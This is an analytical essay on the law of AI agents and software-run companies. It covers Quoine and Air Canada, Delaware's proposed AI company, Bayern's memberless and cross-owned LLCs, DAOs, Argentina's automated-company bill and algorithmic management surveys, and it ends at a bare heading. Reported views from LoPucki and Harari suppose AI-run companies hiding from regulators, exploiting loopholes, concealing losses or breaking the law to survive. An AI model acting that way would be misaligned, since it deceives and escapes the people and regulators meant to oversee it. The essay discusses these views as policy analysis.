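In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered how far people are bound by contracts their programs make. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the flow of price data, and the exchange's software began selling off some customers' holdings. B2C2's program used its fallback price for a nearly empty market and sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

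Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 should not profit from them. Under the law of mistake, this depends partly on what the other party knew, but no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority instead considered what the programmer of B2C2's software had believed. They found that he had not set the fallback price expecting anyone to trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. One judge dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who learned of such prices would immediately have seen a fundamental error.

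The majority's method in *Quoine* works for a program that does only what its programmer specified, but it is much harder to apply to an AI agent that negotiates a price by itself. The engineers who trained the model were not thinking about the particular supplier or market, and the manager who deployed it may have written only a sentence of instructions. A court could look at the manager's knowledge, or perhaps at the information the system had processed, but *Quoine* does not settle which.

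*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a much smaller case, shows how little sympathy a company can expect when it blames its software. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

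Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, meaning he had relied on a careless false statement, so the case is not strictly about contracts. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. But the ruling's central point, that a company is responsible to customers for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, would be hard to dispute in most countries.

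### A purchasing agent with a $50,000 limit

Suppose the board of a Delaware furniture maker passes a resolution letting an AI agent buy supplies for up to $50,000 an order. The operations chief must run the system and report to the board every quarter, and the board can withdraw the permission at any time.

The resolution is almost certainly valid because it covers routine purchases, sets a limit, names a responsible officer and can be revoked by the board. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith. The rule should protect the directors if they learned how the system works and what it might cost them. An order for $30,000 of varnish binds the company because the board authorized the system to place it.

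Then the agent orders $80,000 of oak. The timber merchant has never seen the resolution, the price is normal, and the order comes through the company's usual account. The company very probably has to pay, because it chose to send orders by software and the merchant had no reason to doubt this one. The spending limit is a matter between the board and the people who run the system.

Different facts would change the answer:

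- If the company had told its suppliers that it would not honor automated orders above $50,000, the merchant could not reasonably treat the $80,000 order as one that the company meant to accept.
- If the agent offered $80,000 for oak worth $800, the company could argue that the merchant must have noticed the mistake. US courts allow this defense, though *Quoine* shows that it can fail when software is on both sides.
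- If the company accepted the oak and started making tables from it, it could hardly deny the contract afterwards.

The company cannot recover the overspend from the agent, which owns nothing. It may have a claim against the software supplier, but software contracts often cap liability at a modest sum. The company could discipline the operations chief if he failed to enter the limit in the payment system. The directors should be safe from liability unless they had ignored earlier warnings. Even then, the *Caremark* cases would help shareholders mainly if the purchases broke the law, for example because the timber was illegal.

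The resolution is also flawed because it caps each order but not the total. An agent could place a hundred orders of $49,000 in a day, spending $4.9 million without exceeding its limit. The board would have authorized every order, and each would bind the company.

As the board gives the software broader permission, the legal doubts become less about the contracts and more about the delegation itself. Delaware courts have not ruled on any of the arrangements below, so the right-hand column is an assessment based on the cases above.

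| What the board hands over | Likely position in Delaware |
|---|---|
| Supply orders up to $50,000 each, revocable at will | Valid |
| All purchasing with no cap, and quarterly reports to the board | Probably valid, but perhaps careless in a small company |
| All day-to-day management, with active board supervision | Arguable: *Grimes* allows it for a human chief executive |
| All day-to-day management, while the board sees only the annual results | Doubtful, because the board hardly directs anything |
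| Strategy and the choice of executives, under a contract that obliges the board to follow the system | Probably invalid on the Chancery court's reasoning in *Moelis* |
| Final approval of a merger | Invalid |

The third and fourth arrangements give the software the same powers but differ in what the directors do afterwards. Delaware's guide to its corporate law lists long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's own decisions. A board that still makes those decisions and reviews how the software carries out the plans can reasonably claim to be directing the business.

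### Delaware's proposed test of AI-managed companies

Delaware officials are considering a different approach, in which an AI agent would also be an agent in the legal sense. On July 23, 2025, Governor Matt Meyer signed the Delaware General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), which directs the state's AI Commission and the Secretary of State to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules. Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) confirms that the trial would cover corporate governance and "requires actual legislation to become reality". That December, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) described a subcommittee working on the framework.

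A 36-page draft bill followed in June 2026. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that no legislator had introduced it by November 19. Spotlight Delaware expected the General Assembly to take up the bill in 2027, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would have a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The agent would run the business "without routine human supervision" and keep a signed record of every action. If an AIC lost its manager, the owner would have to run it temporarily and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days.

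The bill would make the manager "an agent of the AIC", which reverses the tool theory. It would also fill the gap that *Quoine* left, because nobody would have to look for a programmer's state of mind. A court would presume that the AI agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. The presumption about knowledge may be too broad. A modern language model can derive a great many facts from its training, including many that it would not bring up while ordering timber, and an AIC might find it hard to show that it did not know one of them.

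The owner would not have to pay the AIC's debts as long as the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted. This protection would not cover fraud, willful violations of law, or business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The owner would have to top up the AIC's capital when necessary, and creditors could enforce that obligation.

A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide which companies could take part. Participants would have to swear that they can shut the agent down. The scheme would last 30 months, and each test at most 24 months. The AIC would have to tell anyone it did business with about the test, the test's expected end date and the owner's liability shield.

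Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a recognized legal form gives injured parties somebody to hold responsible and makes the agent's conduct traceable. They warn that without one, the activity will move offshore. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading industry's part in the project. The state also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in about a third of its revenue, Spotlight Delaware reports, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to the state.

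Critics mainly object to the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered it too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, requested documents from Governor Meyer in a letter on October 26, 2026. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives.

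The shield is less generous than an ordinary LLC's in one respect, because an AIC would have to hold a minimum amount of capital and Delaware requires none of LLCs. A lot depends on that amount, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State. Businesses that trade with an AIC would at least have read the warnings and could ask for a guarantee or payment in advance. A passer-by injured by an AIC's delivery robot would have had no such chance, and the shield would apply to that claim too.

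## Giving software control of a company through its founding documents

*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) describes a way to set up a company run by software so that nobody can withdraw the software's authority or replace it. The founder writes the software's control into the company's documents and then leaves. By contrast, a board that lets software buy supplies can withdraw the permission, and the owner of one of Delaware's proposed AI companies could replace its AI manager. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that LLC law in at least some US states already allows companies without such a check, though probably no legislature intended it to.

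### The zero-member LLC

Suppose that a programmer, Ruth, has written a program that rents storage space from large providers and resells it to the public for cryptocurrency. At the moment the business is hers and the program is her tool. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps that would change this:

1. Ruth forms an LLC, files the paperwork with the state and becomes its only member.
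2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as the program determines.
3. She transfers the computers and the rights in the software to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The program is still not a legal person, but the LLC is, and the program's output now counts as the LLC's decision. When the program accepts a customer, the LLC becomes a party to the contract. The LLC can also own the servers and go to court. The program does not have to be intelligent, but it needs some way to respond to a lawsuit, because a company that fails to respond can lose by default. Ruth could arrange this before leaving by putting a lawyer on retainer.

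The second step relies on an ordinary feature of contracts, which can tie the parties' obligations to something outside the document, such as a published price index. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, extend this to companies by arguing that an operating agreement can adopt the output of a physical system as the company's own act, provided people can observe and prove that output. Bayern argues that an agreement to do whatever a program decides is not too vague to enforce, because courts enforce much vaguer agreements and the drafter can add as much detail as necessary. This seems right for a storage reseller, which has few decisions to make. It is less obvious for a general-purpose AI model instructed to run a business, although an LLC that leaves everything to a human manager is hardly more definite.

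Most of the legal dispute is about the fourth step. Section 701(a)(3) of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a template for state legislation that several states have adopted, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The 90 days allow for temporary gaps, such as when the last parent in a family LLC dies and the children have a month to decide whether to join. Bayern points out that this rule is not on the act's list of rules an operating agreement cannot change. The drafters' later comments also describe it as a default. If so, Ruth's operating agreement could remove it.

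New York's law gives an LLC 180 days, or whatever other period the operating agreement sets, for somebody to step in as a member, and Delaware's rule works in much the same way. Ruth could set that period at 500 years, but a judge in either state would find it easier than under the uniform act to hold that the legislature intended only a temporary gap.

Ruth could still face claims after leaving. An LLC shields its members from the company's debts, but people remain liable for their own wrongs. For example, a customer whose files disappeared could sue her for designing the program carelessly.

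### Two LLCs that own each other

A second version avoids the question of whether an LLC can exist without members. Ruth forms two LLCs, each with an operating agreement that defers to the program. She makes each LLC a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each LLC still has a member, as the statute seems to require, but neither has a human member.

This version relies on LLC statutes, which let one company be a member of another and typically have no rule against circular ownership. Corporate law is stricter. Section 160(c) of Delaware's General Corporation Law removes voting rights from shares that a corporation holds in itself through a company it controls. Bayern adds that neither LLC would ever need to vote, because the operating agreements already determine what each company does.

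The arrangement is vulnerable because each LLC depends on the other. If the state dissolves A for not paying its annual fee and A ceases to exist, B loses its only member and the 90-day rule becomes relevant again. A court might also decide that two shell companies that are members of each other are not the "members" the legislature meant, though it would need a basis outside the statute's wording.

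The founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 members, and the founder has paid 20 of them to always vote no, so none can pass. More simply, four friends could agree that no one may interfere with the program unless all four consent, and that none of them will seek to dissolve the company. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC at a member's request, but rarely do.

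The version with four friends is probably the most realistic because it needs no new reading of the law and supermajority rules are common in small companies. It also gives the software the least complete control, since the friends could all change their minds. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the friends keep formal authority over the company but have made it very hard to turn that into real authority.

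### Would a court accept it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and LLC acts generally assume that members or managers are in charge. Scherer also thought a memberless LLC run by software was too absurd for a court to accept.

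Bayern answers the argument from definitions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same act lets an LLC continue for a while with no members. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so the term does not imply that a member must exist. Virginia and the uniform act also let people form an LLC before it has members. Lawyers keep such "shelf" companies ready for future clients.

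Bayern has the stronger argument here, but it is not enough to show that the technique works. A shelf company is meant to get an owner eventually, as Bayern acknowledges when distinguishing it from a company that software runs. A judge could accept every point about definitions and still decide that the law lets a company go without a member only while it waits for one.

Bayern considers how the question of absurdity would reach a court. In one example, a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover who owns it. They have suffered no legal wrong, so it is unclear what claim they could bring. Dissolving the LLC would achieve little at first, because a dissolved company continues to exist while somebody settles its affairs, which can take years.

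A former owner's creditors and heirs are more likely to sue over a memberless LLC than its neighbors are, because they would have money at stake. If a business owner went bankrupt after giving her business to such an LLC, her creditors would want the servers back. Her heirs might argue that she never validly withdrew as a member. A judge could rule for either group without deciding whether an AI system may own property. No court seems to have ruled on such a company so far.

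Banking rules add an obstacle outside company law. US banks generally have to identify at least one individual with significant responsibility for managing a company before they open its account. The company could use cryptocurrency instead, but only as long as its suppliers accept it.

### Competition between states

Law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he predicted that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-run companies. He wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the idea.

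LoPucki doubted that governments would close the gap, mainly because states compete for company registrations. The state where a company registers collects the fees, but the company may do harm anywhere. A state that banned control by algorithm would lose business to states that allowed it, and existing companies could move. Other states normally apply the home state's law to a company's internal governance, so a single permissive state would be enough to keep the gap open. Bayern also argues that one state is enough, but presents this as an advantage of the technique.

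LoPucki also argued that US states do not know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to change this in 2021 by requiring companies to report the people who own or control them to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this requirement.

Bayern describes LoPucki's reaction as "honest horror" and leaves the benefits and dangers for another occasion. The closest Bayern comes to answering LoPucki is to argue that if companies run by software cause harm, lawmakers should address the harm and not the lack of members. People have used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive apartments, and nobody concludes that LLC statutes are absurd. Bayern's approach is reasonable for harms that somebody can trace and stop, but it does not address LoPucki's concern that the company would conceal what it is and move when a regulator came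 close.

LoPucki's claim that algorithms could lawfully control most types of company in most countries looks too strong if "control" means having no human in any required office, though it is more plausible if the human can be a figurehead. Daniel Häusermann, a Swiss company-law scholar, examined the technique in several countries with Bayern, Möslein and three others. They concluded that most legal systems are less open-ended than the LLC acts of US states. German lawyers, for example, have debated the *Keinmann-GmbH*, a private limited company with no members, since 1915. The prevailing opinion is that it can exist only for a transitional period before its dissolution. It would also need a human director.

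The American record since 2018 partly supports LoPucki. No state appears to have amended its LLC act to require a human controller. LoPucki's theory would also predict the offshore argument for Delaware's draft bill. But that bill would still leave an owner able to shut the software down. States are therefore not yet competing to offer companies with no humans at all, perhaps because there has been little demand for them.

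### Would denying AI personhood help?

Idaho and Utah already deny legal personhood to AI. Such a law would hardly affect Ruth's company, because the program never had personhood and the LLC has it as any LLC does. A ban on AI owning property would also fail, because the LLC owns the servers.

Ohio's pending bill would go further by barring AI from serving as a manager or in a "similar role". That would probably cover an operating agreement that names the program as manager. Ruth's agreement names no manager and only commits the company to act on the program's output, but a court could fairly call that a similar role. The bill would be harder to apply to the four friends, because they could appoint one of themselves as manager and bind that person by contract to follow the program, which would then hold no role.

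Ohio would also have trouble applying its rule to an LLC registered in another state, since it normally leaves internal governance to that state. It could still regulate what the company does in Ohio.

A law aimed at control would need to focus on people. It could require every company to have an identifiable person with the power to overrule its software and the practical means to stop it, which a ban on AI personhood does not do.

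### Statutes for organizations run by code

Some legislatures have passed company laws for decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose rules run partly as code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The code consists of smart contracts, programs that carry out a transaction automatically when certain conditions are met. In most DAOs, people who hold digital tokens make decisions by voting on proposals, and the software mainly carries those decisions out.

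Wyoming's statute, in force since July 2021, treats a DAO as a type of LLC. Originally, founders could choose between management by members and management by algorithm. If they chose the algorithm, the statute placed management in the smart contract itself, provided the contract could be updated. This came close to authorizing Ruth's company outright, though the statute still assumed that the DAO had members. In 2022, after about a year, the legislature removed the option of management by software alone, so that management belongs to the members or to the members together with smart contracts.

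In 2024 Wyoming added a legal form for nonprofit DAOs, which must have at least 100 members. Here too the legislature recognized a role for code in the organization but expected the organization to have people as members.

Ooki DAO shows what can happen when a DAO does not register under any statute. In August 2021, the company bZeroX handed control of its cryptocurrency trading software to the DAO, which was later given that name. One founder had told the community that after the transfer, regulators would find that the founders could do nothing, because they had given everything away. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal trading and not checking customers' identities. bZeroX and its two founders settled for $250,000.

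Ooki DAO had no office or officers, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted it in the DAO's online forum. In December 2022 a federal court in California accepted this method of delivery. It held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose, and that state law allowed the CFTC to sue it. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

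The judgment was against the DAO and did not make individual token holders pay, but the CFTC had argued that people who voted with their tokens were members of the association and personally liable for its debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another federal court in California refused to dismiss a similar claim by users who had lost money when a hacker stole about $55 million. They argued that the token holders were partners in an ordinary partnership, which would make them personally liable for its debts without limit.

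The courts in these cases looked to people, not the software, as the responsible parties, and without a registered company those people had no protection from personal liability. Founders of such projects therefore have a strong reason to register. The cases also weaken the idea that a program can escape the law by having no legal form, at least while some humans still vote on what it does. If a program had no voters, a court could pursue only its designer and whatever assets someone could seize.

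### Argentina's companies bill

Argentina's government has proposed the most ambitious national law of this type. President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace the country's companies law on May 29, 2026, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Accounts differ on how far the bill would let companies do without humans. In a *Financial Times* article that Stevens quotes, Milei described "non-human corporations" in which human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) also describes the bill as one that will allow companies without humans.

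Article 14 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) creates the "automated company". Any type of company qualifies if it conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its bylaws and include the word *Automatizada* in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause.

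Article 14 removes the need for workers but does not mention owners or administrators, who run the company as directors do elsewhere, so the general rules still cover both. A company needs at least one person who commits to contribute to it. Under article 88, its administrators are human or legal persons, and the office is personal and cannot be delegated. Article 92 requires a legal person serving as administrator to designate one human to do the job permanently.

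Article 2 makes this less certain. It turns the bill's rules into defaults that the bylaws can replace, even where an article does not say so, and requires judges to treat a rule as a default when in doubt. A founder could therefore argue that the bylaws may replace the administrators with a program. The bill does not plainly rule this out, but a court would probably reject the argument, since article 88 describes a personal office and article 11 requires companies to publish the administrators' names.

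A human administrator would not need to do much either, because Article 91 allows a company to contract out the management of its business. This does not reduce the administrators' duties or liability, so an administrator could apparently hire an AI service to run everything and remain legally responsible for the result.

Articles 258 to 265 create a separate type of company for DAOs, in which software can have a larger role. A DAO can be wholly or partly autonomous, following rules in its founding document or its "protocol", which the bill defines as the technical and governance rules that determine how it works. The ordinary company rules apply only where they are compatible with this arrangement. The code must be essential to how the company governs itself, so a firm that only keeps its records on a blockchain does not qualify.

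Article 260 requires a DAO to have one or more humans as legal representatives, who deal with outsiders and bind the DAO "in all acts that require human intervention". This role is narrower than an administrator's, and the protocol can apparently decide everything else.

| Role | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | At least one human or legal person | Holders whose identity the DAO has checked |
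| Administrators | Humans, or legal persons that each designate a human, unless the bylaws can override this | The protocol can take over the function |
| Legal representatives | Normally an administrator | One or more humans |
| Employees | None needed | No rule |

A DAO could not copy Ruth's company exactly, because its members must be identified. Article 261 requires a mechanism that lets only identified people acquire or transfer a stake, and the registry can cancel the DAO's registration if the mechanism is missing. The founding document must also identify the smart contract, and the DAO has 30 days to register any replacement. Article 92 also bars DAOs from serving as administrators of other companies.

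Article 262 of the bill makes nobody personally liable for a badly designed protocol. The DAO answers with its own assets, including for what the protocol does automatically. The legal representative is liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the bylaws or the DAO's instructions. The promoter, who signs the founding document and sets up the DAO, has unlimited liability for obligations incurred in forming and registering it, but once the DAO is registered it takes over those obligations and the promoter is free of them. A victim of a badly designed protocol would have to rely on general law, or on article 3, which lets courts look behind a company that somebody uses to break the law or frustrate other people's rights.

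### Milei and Harari on liability

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the proposal in the *Financial Times* in June 2026 (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026). He warned that AI corporations could become experts in exploiting legal loopholes and differences between countries' rules, and that they would be hard to deter (La Nación (2026) translated the passage).

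On June 18, Milei published a reply titled *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He mainly argues that legal personhood gives a business a "net worth" that victims can claim against. If companies run by AI are riskier, he reasons, identifying their assets becomes more important. He prefers such a claim to "no protection at all". He adds that humans also exploit loopholes, and that the penalties for ordinary companies would apply to autonomous ones too.

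This argument depends on who would be liable without the new law. Somebody usually deploys the software, and courts can already hold that person liable without any cap. A company with limited liability would leave victims in these cases less money to claim, though a company with assets would help victims of software that had nobody behind it. How much less depends on the company's capital, which article 30 of the bill lets the members set freely. Delaware's draft at least requires adequate capital.

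Milei also finds a contradiction in Harari's account of punishment. Harari argued that an AI may act recklessly because it cannot go to prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei answers that an AI that fears bankruptcy has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful. Harari's two claims are in some tension, but a system that will do anything to avoid bankruptcy may hide losses or break the law when its money runs low, as some human executives have. The threat of bankruptcy would not deter a system built without the goal of avoiding it, and the system's owner could start another company the next day.

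Harari compared AI corporations to the Dutch East India Company. Milei replied that the state had given that company an army and the right to sign treaties, whereas an Argentine company would remain subject to courts that can dissolve it. The distinction is fair, but it assumes that the courts can find the company's assets before the company moves them abroad. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) groups Milei's plan with campaigns for AI personhood, but the bill gives personhood to companies, not to the AI systems that run them.

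### The change announced in August

The bill also met resistance in the Senate. When the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a committee in June, the objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, according to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The debate then stalled until the governing party revived it on August 11 (Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*). La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported that specialists who appeared before the committee that month disagreed about the bill.

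On August 19 the government gave way on the most controversial point and agreed that companies run by AI would have to name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The change from the May text is smaller than the headline's "retreat" from companies without human participation suggests, because articles 88 and 92 already pointed to a human administrator. The new rule would mainly prevent founders from using article 2 to argue otherwise.

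As of August 20, the Senate was still discussing the bill and the government was still changing it, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate proposal in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), also covers automated companies and DAOs, and has "human responsibility" in its title.

The effect of the government's change will depend on what the final law requires of the responsible person. If it only requires a name on the register, a company could pay somebody to take the blame for decisions they never see. If it also requires that this person have the power to inspect and stop the software, a human would have formal authority over it and at least the means to exercise some real authority.

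## What software already decides about workers

Software can direct people at work without holding an office, being authorized by a board resolution or having a company of its own. For example, an employer can install a scheduling program and have staff work the shifts it produces. Researchers call this *algorithmic management*, the use of software to do all or part of the tasks that human managers traditionally did. The software may be an AI system or a fixed formula. Millions of people already work under such systems, but surveys show much more clearly what firms have installed than what the software decides without human involvement.

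### The functions software performs

In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) classified the ways employers use software to control workers, and many later researchers have used their classification. They started from Edwards's (1979) account of factories and offices, which divided an employer's control into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. They identified two methods for each, which they called the "6 Rs". Employers use software to direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and recommending actions, to evaluate them by recording and rating what they do, and to discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others.

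Assembly lines also set the pace of work, and supervisors have long kept records. Kellogg and colleagues argue that the newer systems collect many more kinds of data, respond at once and are harder for workers to understand. A driver's rating, for example, can change which job they get next, while a traditional review may come months after the work.

The table applies this to the ordinary functions of a manager. It describes common arrangements, and individual firms differ.

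| Function | Data that goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Work history, availability, test answers | A score or shortlist | A recruiter, for candidates who pass |
| Tasks and shifts | Workload, availability, location | A roster or the next job | The worker, sometimes after a manager approves it |
| Pace | Times of earlier tasks | A target rate | The worker |
| Monitoring | Scans, clock-ins, location, keystrokes, calls | A record or an alert | A manager who looks at it |
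| Rating | Output, customer and peer ratings | A score or rank | A manager, or the program that assigns work |
| Pay | Targets met, local demand | Points, a bonus or a fare | Often nobody before it takes effect |
| Discipline | Low scores, refused jobs | A warning or fewer jobs | Usually a manager in ordinary firms, often nobody on platforms |
| Dismissal | Repeated low scores | A recommendation or a closed account | As for discipline |

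*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente et al., 2025), a study for the European Parliament, uses a scale of automation much like the four degrees of handing over a decision. It concludes that most systems now in use assist human managers rather than fully automating their decisions.

In hiring, it can be hard to judge how much the software decides. A recruiter may interview every candidate on a shortlist and choose one without any help from the program. But the recruiter may never see the applicants the program screened out, in which case nobody reviews those rejections.

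The functions also affect one another. Kellogg and colleagues describe a company that gave each contractor a single "kharma" score, based on ratings by managers, colleagues and clients and on whether the contractor kept to budgets and deadlines. The score was formally an evaluation, but it also influenced who got work and pay, because contractors with higher scores got better access to new projects.

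### What managers told the OECD

The most detailed evidence from employers comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, reported on its survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers said whether their firms provided any of 15 kinds of tool:

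- Four kinds instruct workers, by allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients or explaining how to do a task.
- Seven monitor completed work, working time, speed, location, fatigue, health and safety, or the content and tone of calls and messages.
- Four evaluate workers, by setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or keeping a leaderboard.

| Managers whose firms provide | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation | Typical number of tools |
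|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% | 10 or more |
| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% | 3 to 5 |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% | 1 |

Overall adoption varied little among the European countries, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, with Germany and Spain both at 78%. American firms stood out more for the number of tools they used. More than three-quarters of US managers reported at least ten of the 15 tools, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

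Most European monitoring in the survey was fairly mild. De Micheli and colleagues report that 44% of the European firms tracked working time and 40% tracked whether workers had completed their tasks. Only 15% tracked speed, 12% location and 6% the content or tone of conversations. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had software that rewarded good performance and 14% had some that sanctioned poor performance.

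Sixty percent of managers said the tools had improved their own decisions, crediting better information, greater speed and more autonomy. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or a net increase.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, reported by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Managers also said that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations (27%) and that it did not adequately protect workers' health (27%).

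These answers are impressions, and the OECD did not compare the managers' decisions with their outcomes. Managers may well feel that their decisions have improved because they now take less time. The answers about explanation are more informative about authority, because a manager who cannot follow the software's reasoning can still overrule it but has little basis for deciding when to. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that manager has kept formal authority but has probably lost some real authority.

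Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers. The OECD notes that researchers still need to measure how well these safeguards work.

### Why another study found only a quarter

Visionary Analytics, a Lithuanian research agency, found a much lower figure in a study for the European Commission. It found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made (Desmarais, *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*). The agency expected the share to grow rapidly over the next ten years.

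The two figures differ mainly because the OECD's definition includes software that only collects data about workers, while the Commission's quarter refers to workplaces that automate decisions. A bakery whose only tool is an electronic time clock would count as an adopter under the OECD's definition, but presumably not under the Commission's. The OECD attributes its high adoption rates to the breadth of its definition.

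Differences in timing and coverage probably contributed to the gap too. The European Commission's *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management* (2025) covers the period up to September 2023, while the OECD collected its data in 2024. The OECD also surveyed only four EU countries and left out the smallest firms. But a year of growth could hardly triple the share, so the definition must account for most of the gap.

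Estimates of how many firms use algorithmic management depend heavily on how the survey questions are worded. In another 2024 employer survey, the EU's workplace safety agency asked narrower questions, such as whether firms used "machines, systems or computers" to monitor performance, and classified 14.5% of firms across the EU as users. In Germany the figure was 16.5%, compared with 78% in the OECD's survey.

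Estimates from surveys of workers are also hard to reconcile, even when they use the same survey. De Micheli and colleagues calculate from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers. The European Parliament's *Human Work in the Digital Age* (2026) puts the figure at about 26%, using the same survey. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that ran the survey, reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the working hours of 10%. These shares add up to 47%, so a combined total of 42% would mean that hardly anyone was subject to more than one of the three practices. That is unlikely, so the 42.3% estimate probably uses a broader set of questions.

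The survey that comes closest to measuring what software decides is by Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. Working for the Commission's research service, they surveyed 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They asked whether automatic systems sometimes did a manager's tasks "with little or no human input":

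| What an automatic system does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points or prizes | 13% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts after a low rating | 7% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |
| Uses customer ratings to allocate work | 4% |

Some jobs are far from these averages. Of the 188 hotel receptionists in the survey, 37% said that customer ratings automatically determined what work they got. Online platforms use such methods much more than ordinary employers. *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), by the managers' association CEC European Managers, cites a Eurofound survey in which roughly 64 to 70% of online platform workers appeared on leaderboards.

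Even this survey cannot show how often a person reviews the software's decisions. A nurse who receives a roster does not know whether her supervisor corrected it or never opened it. The managers in the OECD survey would have known, but the survey asked them which tools their firms had, not how often anyone reviewed the decisions.

### From a scanner to a sanction

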